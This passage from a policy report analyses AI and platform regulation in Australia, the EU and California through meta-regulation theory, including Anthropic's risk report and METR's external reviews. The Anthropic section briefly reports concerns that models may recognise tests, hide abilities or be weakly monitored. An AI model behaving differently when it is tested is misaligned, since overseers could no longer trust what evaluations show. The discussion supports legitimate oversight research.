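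The researchers recommend a general ban on advertising unhealthy food online, covering brands as well as products. Some of the ads they examined showed no food. In one, McDonald's golden arches traced the path of a bouncing football. A ban that covered only images of food would miss such ads, which is a strong reason to include brands. The study measured what people saw, not what they ate, so evidence that a ban would improve anyone's diet has to come from other research.

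### Advice to government on AI

ADM+S also advised the Australian government on regulating AI. In *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023) gave qualified support to risk-based rules, which impose heavier duties on more dangerous uses of AI. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, led the work, and Parker was one of 27 other contributors. According to the submission, contributors do not necessarily agree with every point, so it is weak evidence of Parker's own opinions.

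Risk-based rules are attractive because they require a company to look for harm while it is designing a system, instead of waiting for somebody to sue. But it is difficult to settle who should decide how risky a system is. The company that builds or uses it usually knows most about it, but has a reason to call the risk low to avoid the heavier duties. Weatherall and colleagues suggest making companies publish some of their assessments, or having the law set a default category and leaving the company to prove that its system is safer.

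Even an honest assessment can be wrong if its categories are crude. A government might class the loss of a welfare payment as reversible because it can restore the money later, but by then the recipient may have missed rent and become homeless.

In their submission, Weatherall and colleagues insisted above all that a duty to assess risk must be backed by liability for the harm when a company ignores a risk, under a law that somebody can realistically enforce. Some harms from AI had no legal remedy in Australia, unlike in similar countries, and overworked regulators handled much of the enforcement. The submission therefore asked for ways for unions and advocacy groups to enforce the law too. Parker had set similar conditions for meta-regulation in 2002.

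In the centre's next submission, *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, Weatherall, Angus and colleagues (2024) kept this position, added detail, and paid more attention to how organisations manage AI. They drew on aviation to point out that a system can be free of errors and still be unsafe, because people may use it badly or in the wrong place. Regulators should therefore look at a company's internal controls as well as its software.

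Weatherall and colleagues also wanted rules to cover the outcomes of automated decisions. Canada's directive on automated decisions in government prescribes clear steps but has few ways to forbid a harmful outcome. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses and requires companies to reduce the risks of others to an "acceptable" level. But it leaves much of the detail to technical standards bodies, and Weatherall and colleagues doubted that these bodies have the legitimacy or expertise to decide, for example, what risk is acceptable when police use AI.

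The 2024 submission treated environmental damage, such as that from data centres' use of energy and water, as part of AI safety. It also noted that Australian consumer guarantees probably applied to the company that sells an AI app but not to the company that made the underlying model. Parker and Haines both contributed, and the environmental argument fits their work on ecological regulation. However, the submission carries the same warning about individual views and does not identify who wrote each part.

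### What Australia decided

The government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024 and abandoned them in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. The plan kept "established laws" as "the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks" (quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*). A new A$30 million AI Safety Institute would help deal with particular harms as they arose. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) reported in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that three months later the institute was still recruiting and the government had dropped a plan for an expert advisory body.

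In *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, published the day the plan appeared, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) argued that existing law would be a more credible safeguard if the government had a timetable for repairing it. They listed overdue reforms to privacy, consumer protection, copyright and automated decisions by government, as well as a digital duty of care. They also thought the plan contained too little about data centres' water use and offered workers retraining without protecting their current working conditions.

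Parliament passed the digital duty of care on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). It requires providers of social media, games, apps and AI chatbots to reduce foreseeable harm before it happens. The opposition leader has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election, and the US ambassador objected that vague definitions of harm would lead platforms to censor lawful speech.

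The Australian Government placed the duty on companies because it considers them "best placed to assess and mitigate" the risks of their own services (*Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, 2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that providers must write a risk assessment every year and identify major design changes that create new harms. This is close to meta-regulation, although that label is again this report's. It also carries the danger that Weatherall and colleagues described in 2023, since a company has a reason to find its own service safe.

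Amendments by the Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, raised the maximum penalty from about A$109 million to 5 per cent of global revenue. A company earning A$100 billion a year could therefore face a penalty of A$5 billion. The law also aims to let people who suffer harm sue platforms themselves (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). That would give affected people a role in enforcement, which Parker had often found they lacked.

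The Australian duty of care is narrower in scope than Europe's rules. The September draft defined a safe online environment in terms of protection from harmful content and conduct. According to a critique from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), this meant the duty was unlikely to cover risks to elections or media freedom, which are central to the Digital Services Act. The same draft, the Australian Government's *Exposure Draft Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would let the online safety regulator order an app store or search engine to remove advertising for apps that make fake nude images. ACMA had lacked this kind of power in the BitStarz case.

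The success of penalties and lawsuits will depend on evidence. Three of Parker's colleagues made this point before the draft appeared. In *Australia wants a 'digital duty of care'*, Carah, Weatherall and Angus (2026) compared platforms with television, where independent agencies measured audiences and anyone could watch a broadcast to check a claim. Platforms now choose the content, sell the advertising, control the data and report on their own performance. Carah and colleagues asked for legal protection for public-interest researchers from retaliation by platforms, data that researchers could export and publish on freely, and stronger rights for Australians to download and donate their own data.

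The government took up at least part of this. According to the law firm Lander & Rogers, the September draft would have let approved researchers access data. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), discusses data access schemes and "sock puppet identities", invented accounts that can show what a platform serves to a certain kind of user. Researchers with official access could learn far more than they can from 2,000 volunteers, including who did not receive an ad. But the platform would still supply the data, so researchers would need an independent sample, such as donated ads, to check whether anything was missing.

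## Meta-regulation in AI law and AI companies (2017 to 2026)

Australia's duty of care will make platforms assess their own risks every year. Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required something similar of organisations that handle personal data. An organisation must write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, for example by letting software score job applicants. Binns (2017), in *Data protection impact assessments*, called this "a meta-regulatory approach". Such assessments began in the 1980s as a voluntary tool.

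Binns uses Parker's term "meta-regulation", which other regulation scholars were also using by 2017, and it partly fits the GDPR's data protection impact assessment. The organisation describes its plan, judges the risk to people and sets out how it will reduce that risk. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority, which can forbid the plan. But if the organisation decides that it has reduced the risk enough, the authority may never see the assessment, and Parker's triple loop depends on reports to the regulator. The GDPR does less for contestation, which mattered most to Parker. An organisation has to ask affected people for their views only "where appropriate" and need not publish its assessment, so a rejected applicant may not know that one exists.

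### From privacy to frontier AI

Hemphill and Longstreet (2023), in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, recommended meta-regulation for American AI policy as a whole. They argued that technology changes faster than legislatures can follow, so the law should rely on what companies and industry bodies already do. They wanted Congress to endorse a set of AI principles, give industry standards bodies and affected groups seats on an advisory committee, and list the existing laws that apply when AI causes harm. They also suggested laws that expire unless Congress renews them, perhaps every three years.

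Hemphill and Longstreet took their definitions of meta-regulation from Grabosky and from Cary Coglianese and Evan Mendelson, and their pyramid from Ayres and Braithwaite. Coglianese and Mendelson define meta-regulation as regulators deliberately inducing companies to develop their own responses to public problems. Parker's version also requires companies to evaluate the results and report them. None of Hemphill and Longstreet's proposals to Congress would require this. They do want consumers to have clear information on how well a company follows its industry's best practice, but they expect insurers, reputation and the media to supply much of the pressure.

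Hemphill and Longstreet's example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers and can audit and punish its members. They propose no body with comparable powers over AI companies. They also report criticism that the authority lacks due process and transparency, so even this stronger model has a problem that Parker would recognise.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes a better case for relying on companies' own controls. It discusses how specific the law should be about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A principle might require these models to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to train them with a particular technique. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce. But the risks are changing quickly and many safety methods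 are new, so a rule could force every company to keep using a method that researchers have abandoned. Companies might also follow a rule without addressing the danger behind it.

Developers know their systems better than regulators do and are best placed to invent safer methods. But their incentives differ from the public interest, so Schuett and colleagues want regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers apply the principles, and governments to build expertise urgently. As knowledge improves, the law should probably become more rule-based.

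The argument also assumes, as Schuett and colleagues state openly, that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, since a reviewer can find a flaw in a safety argument without knowing how to build a safe model. But Parker and Nielsen conceded that judging a compliance system before a breach is hard even in competition law, where regulators have decades of experience. Regulators have much less experience with frontier AI, and waiting for a breach there could do far more harm.

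Schuett and colleagues cite *The Open Corporation* and a later chapter by Parker in a footnote on meta-regulation, but they concentrate on the choice between principles and rules. They leave aside two of Parker's main questions: how a company comes to care about safety, and how the people affected can contest its decisions.

### The European Union's rules, step by step

The EU's AI Act of 2024 combines broad duties with plans that companies write themselves. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold. Article 55 requires the company to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

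In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

A signatory writes two main documents. In its safety and security framework, it explains how it will identify dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and how much of each risk it will accept. In a model report, it applies the framework to one model, describes the test results and safeguards, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the code, outside evaluators should generally test the model too. A company can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

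The Commission's AI Office reads both documents. The public may get a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive material. The office can demand more information and test the model directly or through experts it appoints. A scientific panel can alert the office to a danger, and businesses that build products on the model can complain to the office. Everyone else can complain only to a national authority, although only the Commission enforces the duties on models.

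A company that breaks these duties, deliberately or through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

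California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes more of the paperwork public. A large developer must publish its safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and it may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is very little for such companies. Anthropic alone has computing deals worth $500 billion, according to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose list of criticisms is reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

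Federal law could still displace some of these state rules. Calvin also criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had played a key role in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version.

The assessment of these laws against Parker's conditions is this report's own. The European and Californian laws both require companies to evaluate their own controls and report on them, with penalties attached. Europe's sanctions are more serious, while California gives more support to outsiders and worried employees. Neither gives people who would be harmed by a company's mistake a forum to challenge the risks it accepts. The European law is especially close to the narrowed version of meta-regulation that Parker criticised in 2021.

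### Outside evaluation at Anthropic

Parker's scheme depends on companies admitting their own failures, and Anthropic's reports on its own models show how much a company's self-evaluation can reveal. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for eleven months in 133 million contractor chats, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports.

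Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument on misalignment as a series of claims, which makes the argument easier to dispute. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

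METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, checked the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. The reassurance may not last, because each new model is likely to be more capable.

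Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, so they had no independent records to check it against. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions.

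METR had much wider access for two further assessments in November, both about the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that material had been redacted. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see, which is still better than trusting Anthropic's.

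METR cannot order Anthropic to change anything, but its criticism can influence the company if the company is willing to listen. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. By May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines discussed in the review.

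In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei had compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The comparison fails in the most important respect here, because a bank cannot withdraw its supervisor's powers.

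Other bodies have more authority than METR, but none has to act on its findings. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, may request an outside review of the risk report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The AI Office could treat METR's doubts as a reason to demand information or run its own tests. California's attorney general could sue if Anthropic broke its own framework or misled the public. Parker's triple loop would need an evaluator's findings to trigger formal duties, such as requiring the company to answer the criticisms and a regulator to decide whether the answer is good enough.

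### The withdrawal of two models

In June 2026 the US government took two frontier models off the market without any such process. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even if they worked for American companies. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it suspended both models for everyone the next day. The government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

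This had much the same effect as losing a licence, the top level of the enforcement pyramid. Unlike Ayres and Braithwaite's "benign big guns", the government used its extreme power, without first going through published warnings and fines. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument in the legal publication Lawfare that the government had no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use this power. Earlier that month, the White House had issued an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing.

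The order set up a voluntary framework for frontier models. The government had still not published the framework in October, when Conner (2026) examined it for Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. Companies that have not seen a standard cannot improve their controls to meet it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government applies it evenly.

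Little evidence suggests that the sanction depended on the quality of Anthropic's self-regulation. Tech Policy Press reported that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly eased the ban two weeks later, he cited "appropriate safeguards" for letting trusted partners use Mythos 5, but that concerned access by particular users. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected that an earlier quarrel was the reason. In February, according to the R Street Institute, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to relax contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

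The episode may also make companies less candid. The Center for American Progress traces the government's actions to the announcement in April that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. A developer might decide that saying less about what its next model can do is safer. Parker proposed legal protection for self-evaluations because she foresaw a similar problem with lawsuits.

Anthropic itself has argued that government should be able to block unsafe models, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes. To serve Parker's purpose, that power would need to be set out in legislation and come with a published test of a company's controls and milder penalties to try first. The European Act comes closer to this, although by December 2026 the Commission had had the power to fine for only four months.

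### When companies define their own duties

A regulator with a clear legal mandate may still end up applying the companies' own idea of compliance. Scholars call this legal endogeneity, a concept the sociologist Lauren Edelman developed from American employment law. Employers created grievance procedures to show that they treated staff fairly, and judges came to accept the procedures as evidence of fairness, often without asking whether they worked. *Scoping AI Governance*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, warns that sharing regulation with AI companies can increase their power, because outsiders assume that officials had a real say. It also says that well-designed joint regulation can restrain the industry.

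The same thing could happen under the frontier AI laws. Under the European code, each company proposes how much risk is acceptable, and an inexperienced regulator may judge the proposal mainly by what other companies do. In California, a developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little.

Two of Calvin's criticisms concern this kind of drift. Anthropic revised its voluntary safety policy and dropped a commitment to slow down or stop, regardless of what competitors did, if it could not give enough assurance about risk. It also wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin says is weaker and contains nothing binding on models the company uses internally. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Schuett and colleagues would agree that companies need flexibility while methods are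 changing. But a company that just wanted an easier standard would give the same reason, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would take much of this judgement away from AI companies. They argue that legislatures cannot turn public goals into technical requirements quickly enough, while industry standards bodies make value judgements that elected governments should make. In their scheme, the government sets the outcome, such as the rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's software may approve. It then licenses private regulators, and every bank must hire one. The private regulator could build software to continually sample the bank's transactions, and could penalise violations. The government audits the private regulators against the outcome it set.

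A bank could not operate without a licensed regulator, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. But the bank would still choose which regulator to pay, and a lenient one might win more business. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The danger is greater in frontier AI, which has so few developers that losing one client could ruin a private regulator. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of those clients.

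Hadfield and Clark rely on competition and government audits to keep private regulators honest. Audits should work well for fraud, which is frequent enough to count, but much less well for catastrophes. If a private regulator's clients go five years without a catastrophe, the regulator may have done excellent work or been lucky. To find out which, the government would have to examine the developers' controls itself.
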